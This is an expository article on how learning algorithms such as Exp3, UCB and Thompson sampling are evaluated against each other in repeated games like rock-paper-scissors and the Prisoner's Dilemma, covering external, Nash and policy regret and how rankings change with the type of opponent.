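# Evaluating Learning Algorithms Against Each Other in Repeated Games

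## What happens when two learning algorithms play the same game repeatedly?

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and a learning algorithm is a rule that chooses each move based on past rounds. Game theorists proposed the first such rule in the early 1950s. Related rules now decide which advertisement a website shows a visitor, and some of them face an opponent. In *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020) give the examples of an advertiser whose clicks come partly from fraudsters' bots and a network defender facing an intruder, where neither side initially knows the odds of detection.

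When both algorithms adapt, each is part of the environment the other has to learn, so that environment keeps changing as they learn. If only one adapts, its task resembles any other trial-and-error learning problem.

### Payoff tables and equilibrium

The stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat. With two players it fits into a payoff table. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column at the same moment, and the cell where they cross holds the result. Here is rock-paper-scissors, with the row player's payoff in each cell:

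| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

One number per cell is enough because the game is zero-sum, meaning the column player's payoff is the negative of the row player's. A player who always picks rock will lose to anyone who notices, so it is better to randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on a single action. If the row player uses probabilities p, the column player uses q, and A is the payoff table, the row player's average payoff is pᵀAq, the sum over all cells of the payoff times the cell's probability.

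A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 at equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) shows that in any zero-sum game, the highest average payoff the row player can guarantee itself equals the lowest average payoff to which the column player can limit it. This number is the value of the game, v(A), which is 0 for rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game secures the value even against an opponent who knows its probabilities in advance. But it does not adapt to exploit a weak opponent, so in rock-paper-scissors it averages 0 even against a player who always chooses rock.

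In a general-sum game one player's gain need not be the other's loss. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players would score more if both cooperated (3 each instead of 1). Repetition adds other equilibria. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever, and in the endlessly repeated game neither can do better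 by switching strategies.

An algorithm's seat is its position in the table, row or column. The seats are interchangeable in both of these games, but in many others one seat has an advantage. Papers also differ on which player wants high numbers. In the tables above it is the row player, whereas O'Donoghue and colleagues make it the column player and put their learner in that seat.

### How the algorithms choose

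One way the algorithms common in this literature differ is in what they need to observe. Some need to know what every action would have earned in the round just played. Others receive only the payoff of the action they took, which is called bandit feedback after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".

Fictitious play counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's permanent mixed strategy, and plays the best reply to them. If the opponent has played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, it plays paper, which would earn an average payoff of 0.3 against that mixture. A player using this rule must know its own payoffs and see the opponent's moves. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015) call the assumption of a permanent strategy naive in *A Computationally Efficient Implementation of Fictitious Play for Large-Scale Games*, since the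 opponent's strategy may well change.

Q-learning comes from research on single agents. In its single-state form it keeps one running estimate Q(a) for each action, with no memory of who did what in earlier rounds. After playing a and receiving the payoff r, it sets

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α (r + γ max Q),

where α is the learning rate, γ is the weight on future payoffs, and max Q is the highest current estimate. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, an estimate of 2 followed by a payoff of 5 becomes 2.3. The algorithm usually plays the action with the highest estimate and now and then a random one. It has no model of the opponent at all. As Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, observe, it treats the other player as part of a noisy environment.

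Multiplicative weights gives each action a weight, plays actions with probability proportional to their weights, and after each round multiplies each action's weight by a factor that depends on what that action would have earned. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) describes it as a soft version of fictitious play because better actions become more likely, but the algorithm does not switch entirely to the best one.

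Exp3 adapts this idea to bandit feedback, where the algorithm observes only the payoff of the action it chose. It divides that payoff by the probability of choosing that action and estimates zero for all the others, which makes the estimates correct on average. For example, a payoff of 1 from an action chosen with probability 1/4 counts as 4. In a small share of rounds, Exp3 chooses uniformly at random so that it keeps trying every action.

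Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms use optimistic estimates of uncertain payoffs. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' version for payoff tables, the learner averages the payoffs seen in each cell and adds a bonus that shrinks with more visits to that cell. It then plays an equilibrium strategy for the resulting table. Rarely visited cells therefore look attractive until more evidence lowers their estimates.

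Thompson sampling uses randomness instead of a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible payoffs, draws one possibility from it, and acts as though the draw were true. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two well-tested actions that succeed about 60% and 40% of the time and a third that has been tried only a few times. The algorithm next chooses the first with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18, and the second almost never. The tutorial's basic model assumes that success rates stay fixed. In a game with a payoff table, the algorithm draws a whole table and plays an equilibrium strategy for it.

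### Three rounds by hand

When two copies of multiplicative weights play rock-paper-scissors, their updates can be worked out by hand. Each copy starts with a weight of 1 on every action. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by 1 + η × (what that action would have earned against the opponent's actual move), where η is the step size. Arora and colleagues give this rule with costs instead of payoffs and allow a step size of at most 1/2.

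Suppose that in round 1 the row player draws scissors and the column player draws rock. Against rock, paper earns 1 and scissors earns −1, so the row player's weights for rock, paper and scissors become 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and its probabilities become 33%, 50% and 17%. The column player faced scissors, so its weights become 1.5, 0.5 and 1. The table continues the match, with probabilities in the order rock, paper, scissors.

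| Round | Row player's probabilities | Column player's probabilities | Row player's expected payoff | Moves drawn (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33% | 33, 33, 33% | 0 | scissors, rock |
| 2 | 33, 50, 17% | 50, 17, 33% | +0.08 | paper, rock |
| 3 | 29, 64, 7% | 27, 18, 55% | −0.08 | paper, scissors |
| 4 | 52, 39, 9% | 12, 16, 72% | +0.06 | |

By round 3 the row player has seen rock twice and leans heavily towards paper. But the column player has learned from the row player's paper and moved to scissors, so paper is no longer a good response. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the row player's expected payoff would be 0.57 and still rising. One round later the row player has moved to rock, and the advantage has changed sides again.

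### Two kinds of regret

Raw payoffs are hard to judge without a benchmark. Regret provides one by measuring the gap between what an algorithm earned and what some alternative would have earned. The two most common versions of regret use different alternatives.

External regret compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. If the players chose iₜ and jₜ in round t, the row player's external regret after T rounds is

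maxᵢ Σₜ A(i, jₜ) − Σₜ A(iₜ, jₜ).

The formula keeps the opponent's sequence of moves fixed and calculates what one unchanging action would have earned against it. Arora and colleagues prove that, with payoffs between −1 and 1, n actions and a well-chosen η, the expected external regret of multiplicative weights over T rounds is at most 2√(T ln n). For three actions and 1,000 rounds, that is about 66, or less than 0.07 a round. The limit holds for any sequence of moves, even one picked by an adversary who can see the learner's probabilities.

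Nash regret compares the learner with the value of a zero-sum game:

T × v(A) − (expected total payoff over T rounds).

Nash regret, which measures how far a learner's total reward falls short of the game's value v(A) per round, can never exceed expected external regret. An equilibrium strategy would have averaged at least v(A) against the opponent's moves, and the best single action does at least as well as any mixture. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis (2025) note in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* that Nash regret can also be negative, because the opponent may play badly. O'Donoghue and colleagues consider a rock-paper-scissors opponent who always mixes in the proportions 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, against whom rock earns 0.4 a round. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that keeps to the equilibrium has a Nash regret of 0 and an external regret of about 400, while one that always plays rock has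 a Nash regret of about −400 and an external regret of 0. However, the learner that always plays rock would lose every round if the opponent switched to paper.

A learner can achieve low Nash regret against any opponent. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose Nash regret over T rounds grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of T, with a constant that depends on the game. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies this bound by less than four, while a bound proportional to √T would grow about 32-fold. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the payoff table and the learner's current probabilities, but the learner has to see the opponent's moves.

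When both players in a zero-sum game have low external regret, their overall frequencies of play come close to an equilibrium. The row player's regret per round is the most that any row could have earned against the column player's overall frequencies, minus the payoff the row player actually received. The column player's regret per round is that same payoff, minus the least that any column would have conceded against the row player's overall frequencies. Adding the two regrets cancels the actual payoff and leaves the most minus the least. If neither regret exceeds ε per round, this difference is at most 2ε, and the value of the game lies between the two amounts.

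Two learners can have average strategies close to equilibrium while both are easy to beat at almost any given moment. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, analysed a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights, in continuous time. They proved that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began again and again. For play in separate rounds, Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that players using multiplicative weights move away from such an equilibrium instead of cycling. When the players draw their moves at random, as they did above, *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play concentrates around pure strategies, the opposite of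 equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors.

In general-sum games, two no-regret algorithms can settle on an outcome that is bad for both. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, ran 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1. Two multiplicative-weights players settled on defection within the first 100 rounds and averaged 0.11 each. Both had low external regret, because defecting was the best reply to everything the other player did.

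### The ladder of test opponents

Evaluating a learning algorithm requires choosing its opponents. The usual choices range from opponents whose play doesn't depend on the learner's actions to opponents that also learn.

1. A fixed, or stationary, opponent draws its action from the same probabilities in every round.
2. A changing but indifferent opponent alters its probabilities for reasons unrelated to the learner. O'Donoghue and colleagues call theirs "nature" and have it switch to a new random mixture every 50 rounds. Traffic on a commuter's route behaves in much this way.
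3. A best-response opponent knows the payoff table and the learner's current probabilities and picks whatever hurts the learner most. Facing the row player of round 3 above, it would choose scissors and hold that player to an average of −0.36.
4. In self-play the opponent is a second copy of the same algorithm. One copy's win in a zero-sum game is the other's loss, so the score reveals little, and O'Donoghue and colleagues instead add up the absolute distance between each round's expected payoff and the value of the game.
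5. In a head-to-head match the opponent is a different algorithm that also learns.

The five opponents are not ordered simply by difficulty. The best-response opponent is the harshest, but it is easy to describe because its move depends only on the learner's probabilities in the current round. A copy of the learner may do far less damage but be much harder to predict, because its next move depends on the whole history of the match, including the learner's own moves.

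### Why there is no best way to play a learner

An optimal policy exists against a fixed opponent. If the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with constant probability q, defecting earns 1 + q more per round than cooperating, so it is the best action for every q. In other games the best action depends on the opponent's probabilities, but the learner can always find it by experiment. A bad experiment lowers the learner's payoff only in the rounds it uses. The search is harder if the opponent's play changes over time, even when it doesn't respond to the learner's moves, because the best action may change too.

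Now suppose the opponent follows one of two deterministic strategies over 100 rounds. The first is to cooperate unconditionally. The second is grim trigger, which cooperates until the player defects and then defects in every later round. A player who always defects earns 500 points against the unconditional cooperator and 104 against grim trigger, while a player who always cooperates earns 300 against either. The player can tell the two apart only by defecting, but a first defection in round 10 limits the total against grim trigger to 122 points. No policy does best against both opponents, because the defection that would identify grim trigger also ends its cooperation.

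Real learners are seldom as unforgiving as grim trigger, but what they do later also depends on what the other player does now. Zawadzki and colleagues note that an optimal policy is well defined in a stationary environment, but against an opponent that reacts, the best policy depends on the opponent's strategy and there is no global optimum.

External regret misses this dependence because it holds the opponent's moves constant. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for 100 rounds each earn 300, and each has an external regret of 200, since defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. But a player who defected throughout would have earned only 104, because the other would have defected from the second round on. Policy regret, a later measure, accounts for how the opponent would have reacted.

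## Why does a good record against fixed opponents not predict a good record against learners?

A fixed opponent keeps making the same mistakes however long a learner takes to find and exploit them. An opponent that knows the game, or is also learning it, can hide the payoffs the learner most needs to see and punish it for settling on one action. An algorithm that does best against one kind of opponent can therefore do worst against another. When O'Donoghue and colleagues ran the same algorithms against several kinds of opponent, the ranking changed each time.

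### An opponent that keeps the learner uncertain

Thompson sampling acts on a random draw of the payoffs. When there is no opponent, a mistaken draw leads to a bad action, and the payoff from that action corrects the estimate behind the mistake. O'Donoghue and colleagues built a small game in which the correction never comes. The learner is the column player and wants high numbers:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
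|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | r | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | −1 |

The learner knows every entry except r, which is either 1 or −1, and starts by giving both values the same probability. The opponent knows that r is 1.

If r is 1, column 1 pays more than column 2 in both rows, so the learner should always play it. The row player, who wants low numbers, then plays row 2, and the value of the game is 0. If r were −1, each column would lose 1 in one row, and in equilibrium the learner would play each column half the time.

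The opponent plays row 2 every time, and the payoffs in that row don't depend on r, so Thompson sampling never changes its odds. In each round, it has an even chance of drawing r = 1 and playing column 1. Otherwise it draws r = −1 and picks a column at random, so it plays column 2 in a quarter of all rounds. It loses 1 point each time it does, an average of 0.25 a round, or 250 points after 1,000 rounds and 250,000 after a million.

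An opponent that always plays row 2 is fixed, but it does so much damage only because someone who knew r chose it. If it played row 1 in just one round out of ten, the learner would land on the unknown cell in 7.5% of rounds and, ignoring noise, would discover r after about 13 rounds on average. Tests against randomly chosen fixed opponents would therefore almost always miss the weakness.

Algorithms that rely on optimism avoid this problem. K-learning, for example, scores actions with a formula that gives extra weight to favourable possibilities. It plays column 1 in every round of this game and has no regret, although it never learns r either. Overestimating r is safer than underestimating it here. If r were −1 and an optimistic learner played column 1 as if r were 1, the opponent could exploit the error only by playing row 1, and the payoff would then reveal r.

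UCB's regret bound rests on the same reasoning. With high probability, every entry in its optimistic table is at least as large as the true one, so the learner's shortfall in a round is at most the average bonus of the cell the players land on. Each visit shrinks that cell's bonus. For a table with m rows, k columns and payoffs between 0 and 1, UCB's Nash regret over T rounds is at most 1 + 2√(mkT ln(2mkT²)) against any opponent. For a 3×3 table, this limits average regret to 0.78 a round over 1,000 rounds, which is a weak guarantee, and to 0.033 a round over a million.

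An opponent can still exploit UCB by changing its strategy partway through a match. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) constructs such an opponent for a 2×2 game whose equilibrium mixes both actions. For about half the match, the opponent plays close to its own equilibrium strategy, against which every learner earns roughly the value of the game. Those rounds also determine how often UCB visits each cell, and the resulting unequal bonuses shift its strategy slightly away from equilibrium. The opponent then switches to best responses. UCB corrects the shift so slowly that its regret grows in proportion to √(T log T), although nothing in its first-half score indicated this weakness.

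### Why self-play reverses the verdict

O'Donoghue and colleagues also ran rock-paper-scissors for 1,000 rounds, with random noise added to every payoff, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Thompson sampling, UCB and K-learning all looked good in self-play, but Thompson sampling lost heavily against a best-response opponent.

Two copies of Thompson sampling make the same kind of mistake, and neither can exploit the other's errors because neither has the true payoff table. The best-response opponent has both that table and the probabilities the learner computed from its latest draw. Against this opponent, errors that would otherwise cancel out over many draws lower the learner's payoff each time.

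Thompson sampling's good result in self-play extends beyond one game. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, analyse a version in which a single learner chooses for both players. It draws one table per round and has both sides play an equilibrium of that table. They measure the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response to the other's current strategy. In any game with a unique equilibrium, the total gap over T rounds grows no faster than √T, and no faster than log T if the equilibrium is pure. In all six of their test games, each run for 100,000 rounds, Thompson sampling finished with a smaller total gap than UCB, although UCB is the safer choice against an informed opponent.

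In the 2×2 game, when the shared draw is r = −1, the row player also mixes half and half, so the players land on the unknown cell in a quarter of those rounds, or an eighth of all rounds. Without noise, they would discover r after eight rounds on average.

Exp3 showed the opposite pattern. In self-play, its two copies circled the equilibrium without getting closer to it, each winning for a while and then losing. Against the best-response opponent, Exp3 slowly approached the equilibrium.

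Exp3's regret bound explains both results. Its external regret, and therefore its Nash regret, is small against any opponent. Against a best-response opponent, the learner's expected payoff never exceeds the value of the game, so no round can make up for a loss in another. The total shortfall can then stay small only if the shortfall is small in nearly every round, which in rock-paper-scissors means playing close to the equilibrium mixture, the only strategy with no shortfall. In self-play, rounds above the value offset rounds below it, so the total stays small while the strategies keep moving.

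The results differed again in head-to-head matches, where neither seat had an advantage. UCB and K-learning both beat Exp3 easily, and UCB had a slight edge over K-learning. Exp3's regret bound did not prevent it from losing steadily while it learned.

### A random game with ten actions

The sharpest reversal came in a larger game, where O'Donoghue and colleagues gave the learner ten actions and its opponent five, and drew each payoff at random around a mean of 0.5. The opponent was either "nature", which changed its mixture every 50 rounds, or a best-response player. Along with the algorithms already described, they tested naive versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, which ignore the opponent's moves and treat each action as if it had a fixed average payoff. The table gives the mean return per round and the share of returns below zero, over 1,000 rounds and 100 runs.

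| Algorithm | Mean against nature | Below zero | Mean against best response | Below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive UCB | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100% |
| Naive Thompson sampling | 1.159 | 15.9% | −1.703 | 100% |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| UCB | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.7% | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.787 | 2.3% | 0.027 | 37.4% |

Naive UCB had the highest mean against nature and the lowest against the best-response opponent. K-learning rose from fifth place to first.

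Nature's probabilities don't depend on what the learner does, and each action has a fixed average payoff for 50 rounds at a time. An algorithm that assumes fixed averages can quickly find a good action and stay with it. The same approach does very badly against the best-response opponent. Once the learner concentrates on one action, the opponent picks whichever of its five moves gives that action the lowest payoff, and if the learner switches, the opponent does the same to the new action. The algorithms that solve an estimated table spread their play over several actions, so no single reply hurts them as much.

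Even against nature, the mean return is an incomplete measure of performance. K-learning earned about a quarter less than naive UCB on average, but its returns fell below zero one-twentieth as often. Such problems include clinical trials in which doctors observe some characteristic of the patients only after treatment. Someone running such a trial might well prefer K-learning despite its lower mean.

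### What Exp3 loses when a weak opponent changes

Some of those negative returns came from learners that had adapted too closely to nature's last mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, Exp3 moves towards playing rock all the time against an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors in the proportions 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. UCB and K-learning move towards equilibrium play instead, because they use the opponent's moves only to learn the payoff table, not to predict its next move.

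Exp3 chooses according to each action's estimated total payoff so far. After 1,000 rounds against this opponent, the totals are on average about 400 for rock, 0 for scissors and −400 for paper. If the opponent then switches to paper in every round, rock's total falls by 1 a round while the total for scissors rises by 1, so scissors needs 200 rounds to catch up. With the settings that O'Donoghue and colleagues used, Exp3 would lose roughly 160 points in that time if its estimates stayed close to their averages.

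Exp3 would still be well ahead over the whole match, since it had won nearly 400 points before the switch. The researchers likewise note that its final regret may be no worse than that of the robust algorithms. But the early gains don't help if they came in training and only the later rounds count. A developer who trained Exp3 against the weak opponent would see it score about 0.4 points a round, and the next opponent could begin by taking nearly a point a round from it.

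### What safety costs

Equilibrium play has the opposite drawback of failing to exploit weak opponents. Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, told entrants that a program choosing at random was certain to finish in the middle of the rankings for this reason. He distinguished optimal play, which never loses on average, from maximal play, which takes risks to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. His contest had two formats. The round robin counted the size of each win, which rewarded programs that exploited weak ones. The elimination format removed the lowest finishers step by step, which rewarded programs that could beat strong opponents, even narrowly.

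Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, turned 43 programs from Billings's contests into a test with two scores. The first is the average return over a 1,000-round match against a program drawn at random from the 43. The second is exploitability, which they usually estimate as how much the player loses to whichever of the 43 beats it by the most. A random player's average return was 0.00, and that of the best program, Greenberg, was 288.15.

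High returns can go with serious weaknesses. A program called Phasenbott had the third-highest return, 232.25, but lost by 111.71 to the opponent it did worst against. R-NaD, a training method that aims at equilibrium, produced a player that was hard to exploit but exploited nobody. Memory raised both return and exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues tested regret matching, a simple rule with low external regret. When it ignored the latest moves, its return was 48 and its exploitability 27. When it kept separate records for each possible outcome of the previous round, they rose to 165 and 76. Using the previous two rounds added only 11 more points of return but 73 of exploitability.

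A high return doesn't always come with high exploitability. Greenberg had the highest return, and the other programs could barely exploit it, with an exploitability of only 3.65. But testing against existing programs can understate how exploitable a player is. When the researchers trained reinforcement-learning algorithms specifically to beat each program, the average exploitability rose from 316 to 420.

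A good record against programs seen in training can also overstate how well an algorithm will do, even against other programs. IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a neural network, reached a return of about 220 when it trained and played against the whole population. When it trained on 33 programs and played the other ten, it averaged between 120 and 130.

### Combining several tests

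Some researchers define a good algorithm by how it performs against more than one kind of opponent. In *AWESOME*, Conitzer and Sandholm require an algorithm, at minimum, to learn to play optimally against stationary opponents and to converge to a Nash equilibrium in self-play. Their algorithm adapts while the other players appear stationary and otherwise switches to an equilibrium strategy computed in advance. It was the first algorithm proven to have both properties in all finite repeated games.

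In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham (2004) require a learning algorithm to earn nearly the best possible payoff against a chosen class of opponents. Against everyone else, it must earn at least its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. It must also do nearly as well as possible in self-play, and reach all these payoffs quickly. Powers and Shoham prove that their algorithm meets the criteria when the chosen class consists of stationary opponents.

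A different learning algorithm falls outside the chosen class in that proof, so the criteria guarantee only the security level against it. In rock-paper-scissors that is an average of 0, which a player can get by choosing moves uniformly at random. Two algorithms could both satisfy the criteria and still earn very different average payoffs against a range of other learners.

Later work has strengthened the guarantees that hold against every opponent. O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured that regret growing only with the logarithm of T was impossible in general against all opponents, though it might be possible in self-play. Maiti and colleagues came close, with regret that grows as the square of the logarithm. Their algorithm for 2×2 games needs only bandit feedback, while the one for larger tables needs a noisy reading of every cell after each round. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial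 Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, argue that self-play is an unrealistic assumption in many practical situations, and they also allow an arbitrary opponent. They prove a logarithmic bound for games with a strict pure equilibrium, but they measure regret against the best payoff a player could guarantee with a single action. In rock-paper-scissors that payoff is −1 a round, the worst possible score, so even the worst play doesn't fall short of it.

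Which opponent is harshest depends on how performance is measured. Maiti and colleagues show that in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can make a low-regret learner's external regret grow at least as fast as √T and still lose to it by a constant amount per round. The learner's regret is high because the opponent plays so badly that the best fixed action in hindsight would have won even more. An evaluator who looked for the opponent that caused the most external regret could therefore choose one that the learner beats.

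### When practice teaches the opponent

All these tests rely on the opponent playing the same way afterward, but an opponent that learns from the test may not. The poker program Libratus, for example, spent the nights of a 120,000-hand match computing new responses to the bet sizes its human opponents had used most. Those players could find out whether a bet size worked only by using it, and each use made the program more likely to compute a response to it.

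Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player who tries out strategies in practice games and then either chooses one for the next game or declines to choose. Their introductory example is a game with a pile of stones. On each turn a player must take either one stone or two, and the one who empties the pile wins. The strategy being tested succeeds only if the opponent makes a mistake at one particular position, and the opponent becomes less likely to make a mistake each time it reaches that position.

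Suppose a player wins whenever its opponent makes an error, and the opponent's chance of an error starts at 90% and falls by 1% of its current level after each game as it learns. Over 50 practice games the player would win about 71% of the time on average, but this record would overstate its chance of winning the next game, which would be only 54%.

More data doesn't remove the difficulty, because an opponent can play identically for n games and then fix its weakness. The first n results look the same as they would against an opponent that never changes, so the player can't use them to distinguish the two. If the player stops testing once its results pass some threshold, an opponent that sees the same results can predict when this will happen and fix the weakness just before the game that counts. Lyu and Xu prove that no stopping rule based only on the sequence of wins and losses can be reliable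 against such opponents and still select good strategies often enough.

One solution is to make the stopping time partly secret. The player draws a random threshold that the opponent can't see, accumulates evidence that the strategy wins often enough, and stops when the evidence passes the threshold. Each game can add only a little evidence, so the opponent has little chance of choosing the right moment to change. The method assumes that once the opponent has pushed a strategy's winning chance below the target, it doesn't rise above the target again while the player keeps using that strategy.

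Secrecy increases the number of practice games a player needs. If ε is the acceptable probability of choosing a strategy that no longer meets the target, that number grows in proportion to 1/ε. Against opponents known never to change, it would grow only with ln(1/ε). Reducing ε from 5% to 1% multiplies 1/ε by five and ln(1/ε) by about one and a half. The player must play the larger number of games even if the opponent turns out not to adapt, because the player can't know that in advance. The strategy's advantage also has to last through all those games.

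Lyu and Xu applied their method to recorded rock-paper-scissors matches between 21 people and a program. The program counted how often each person repeated a move, switched to the move that beat it, or switched to the move that lost to it. It then predicted that the person would follow their most common habit and played the counter. Starting from the program's counts after round 100, Lyu and Xu simulated a player who tested each habit as a strategy, looking for one with at least a 55% chance of winning the next round. With up to 80 more rounds available, their method found a strategy that still met this target in 8.81% of simulations. With 200 rounds available, it did so in only 1.55%, and the three other methods they tried never chose a strategy. The first test lasted 2 rounds when 80 were available and 32 when 200 were available, so the program had more time to learn the strategy before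 the player finished testing it.

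## What does regret measure when the opponent reacts?

Because external regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, it can favour the worse of two players when the opponent reacts to what they do.

### One hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

Suppose two players each face tit-for-tat for 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One always cooperates and the other always defects.

As before, the cooperating player earns 300 and has an external regret of 200. The defecting player faces one cooperative move and 99 defections, and earns 5 + 99 = 104. Cooperating against those same moves would have earned 3, so the external regret is 0.

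Policy regret is instead based on what a player would have scored if the match were replayed with different moves and the opponent reacted to them. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperated from the start would have scored 300 and one who defected from the start would have scored 104, so 300 is the benchmark for both players.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 300 | 104 |
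| External regret | 200 | 0 |
| Policy regret (constant actions) | 0 | 196 |

The two kinds of regret rank the players in opposite orders, and learning algorithms can show the same reversal. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, paired six learning algorithms with four opponents for 1,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and averaged the results over 50 trials. Against three of the opponents, the algorithms with lower external regret tended to earn more. Against the fourth, an algorithm called S that judges its payoffs against an aspiration level, the algorithms with higher external regret earned substantially more.

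### Counting the opponent's reactions

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret because external regret evaluates alternative moves as if the opponent were still reacting to the player's original ones. They also point out that an algorithm can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look bad. For example, constant defection keeps tit-for-tat defecting, and cooperation earns nothing against a defector.

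Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the player's payoff in round t after it has made the moves a₁ to aₜ. The payoff depends on the earlier moves because the opponent has seen them. Policy regret after T rounds is

maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

External regret has the same second term as policy regret, but its first term is maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a), which changes only the current move and keeps the earlier ones as played. If the opponent ignores the player's moves, the two measures are equal.

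No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose a player has two actions, and the opponent knows which one the player is more likely to choose first. If the player chooses that action, the opponent sets every later payoff to 0, and otherwise to 1. On average, the player loses at least half of the available payoff. Its external regret is still zero, because both actions earn the same from the second round on.

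Arora, Dekel and Tewari assume that the opponent's reply depends only on the learner's last m actions. Tit-for-tat fits this assumption with m = 1. A bad experiment can then hurt the learner for only m rounds, and after playing an action m times in a row, the learner sees the payoff it would get by always playing that action.

One method runs an existing bandit algorithm in batches. The algorithm picks an action, repeats it for a batch, and updates once, on the batch's average payoff. With batches of ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a cooperative batch averages 3 if the previous batch was also cooperative and 2.7 if it wasn't. A defecting batch averages 1.4 after cooperation and 1 after defection. Cooperation has the higher average in every case, whereas defection has the higher payoff in any single round.

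The external regret of Exp3 grows in proportion to √T, and the policy regret of its batched version in proportion to T^(2/3). Halving the bound on regret per round therefore takes four times as many rounds for Exp3 and eight times as many for the batched version. Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no algorithm with bandit feedback can improve on the T^(2/3) rate.

### When the opponent has its own payoffs

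The opponent that punishes a first move forever gains nothing from it. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) ask in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* whether external and policy regret still conflict when the opponent is another player pursuing its own payoff.

They begin with an artificial payoff rule under which the two measures conflict. Each round, a player chooses between actions A and B. If the player's previous two moves were the same, repeating that move earns 1/2 and switching earns 1. If they were different, either move earns 0. A player who always chooses A earns 1/2 a round but has an external regret of 1/2 a round, because B would have earned 1 after every pair of A's. A player who alternates between A and B earns nothing and has no external regret, because neither action would have earned anything in any round.

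Arora, Dinitz and colleagues state a stronger result, that low external regret always means high policy regret, and vice versa. The rule as they describe it has an exception. A player who repeats A, A, B, B earns 1 and 0 in turn, for an average of 1/2. The best constant action earns the same average, so the player has no policy regret, and the player's external regret is below zero.

"Policy Regret in Repeated Games" proves that external regret and policy regret can both be low in a game between two learners if both algorithms have low external regret and are stable. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last m moves barely changes the probabilities it assigns to its own moves, meaning that the changes summed over T rounds grow more slowly than T. Exp3 and multiplicative weights both qualify.

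The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because its version of policy regret replaces only the learner's last m moves in each round. If the opponent hardly responds to those m moves, this measure differs little from external regret. Liu and colleagues object that the stability assumption restricts how far the opponent can adapt. Tit-for-tat violates the assumption, since changing one move turns certain cooperation in the next round into certain defection. Low policy regret in this sense is also compatible with the mutual defection that Xu and colleagues observed between two multiplicative-weights players.

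### Why forgiving opponents are not enough

The opponents in these impossibility arguments punish early mistakes forever. Crandall gives the extreme example of an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates permanently only if the learner's first 100 moves match a secret sequence. But *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) argues that the no-regret guarantee fails even if only one player is slightly responsive.

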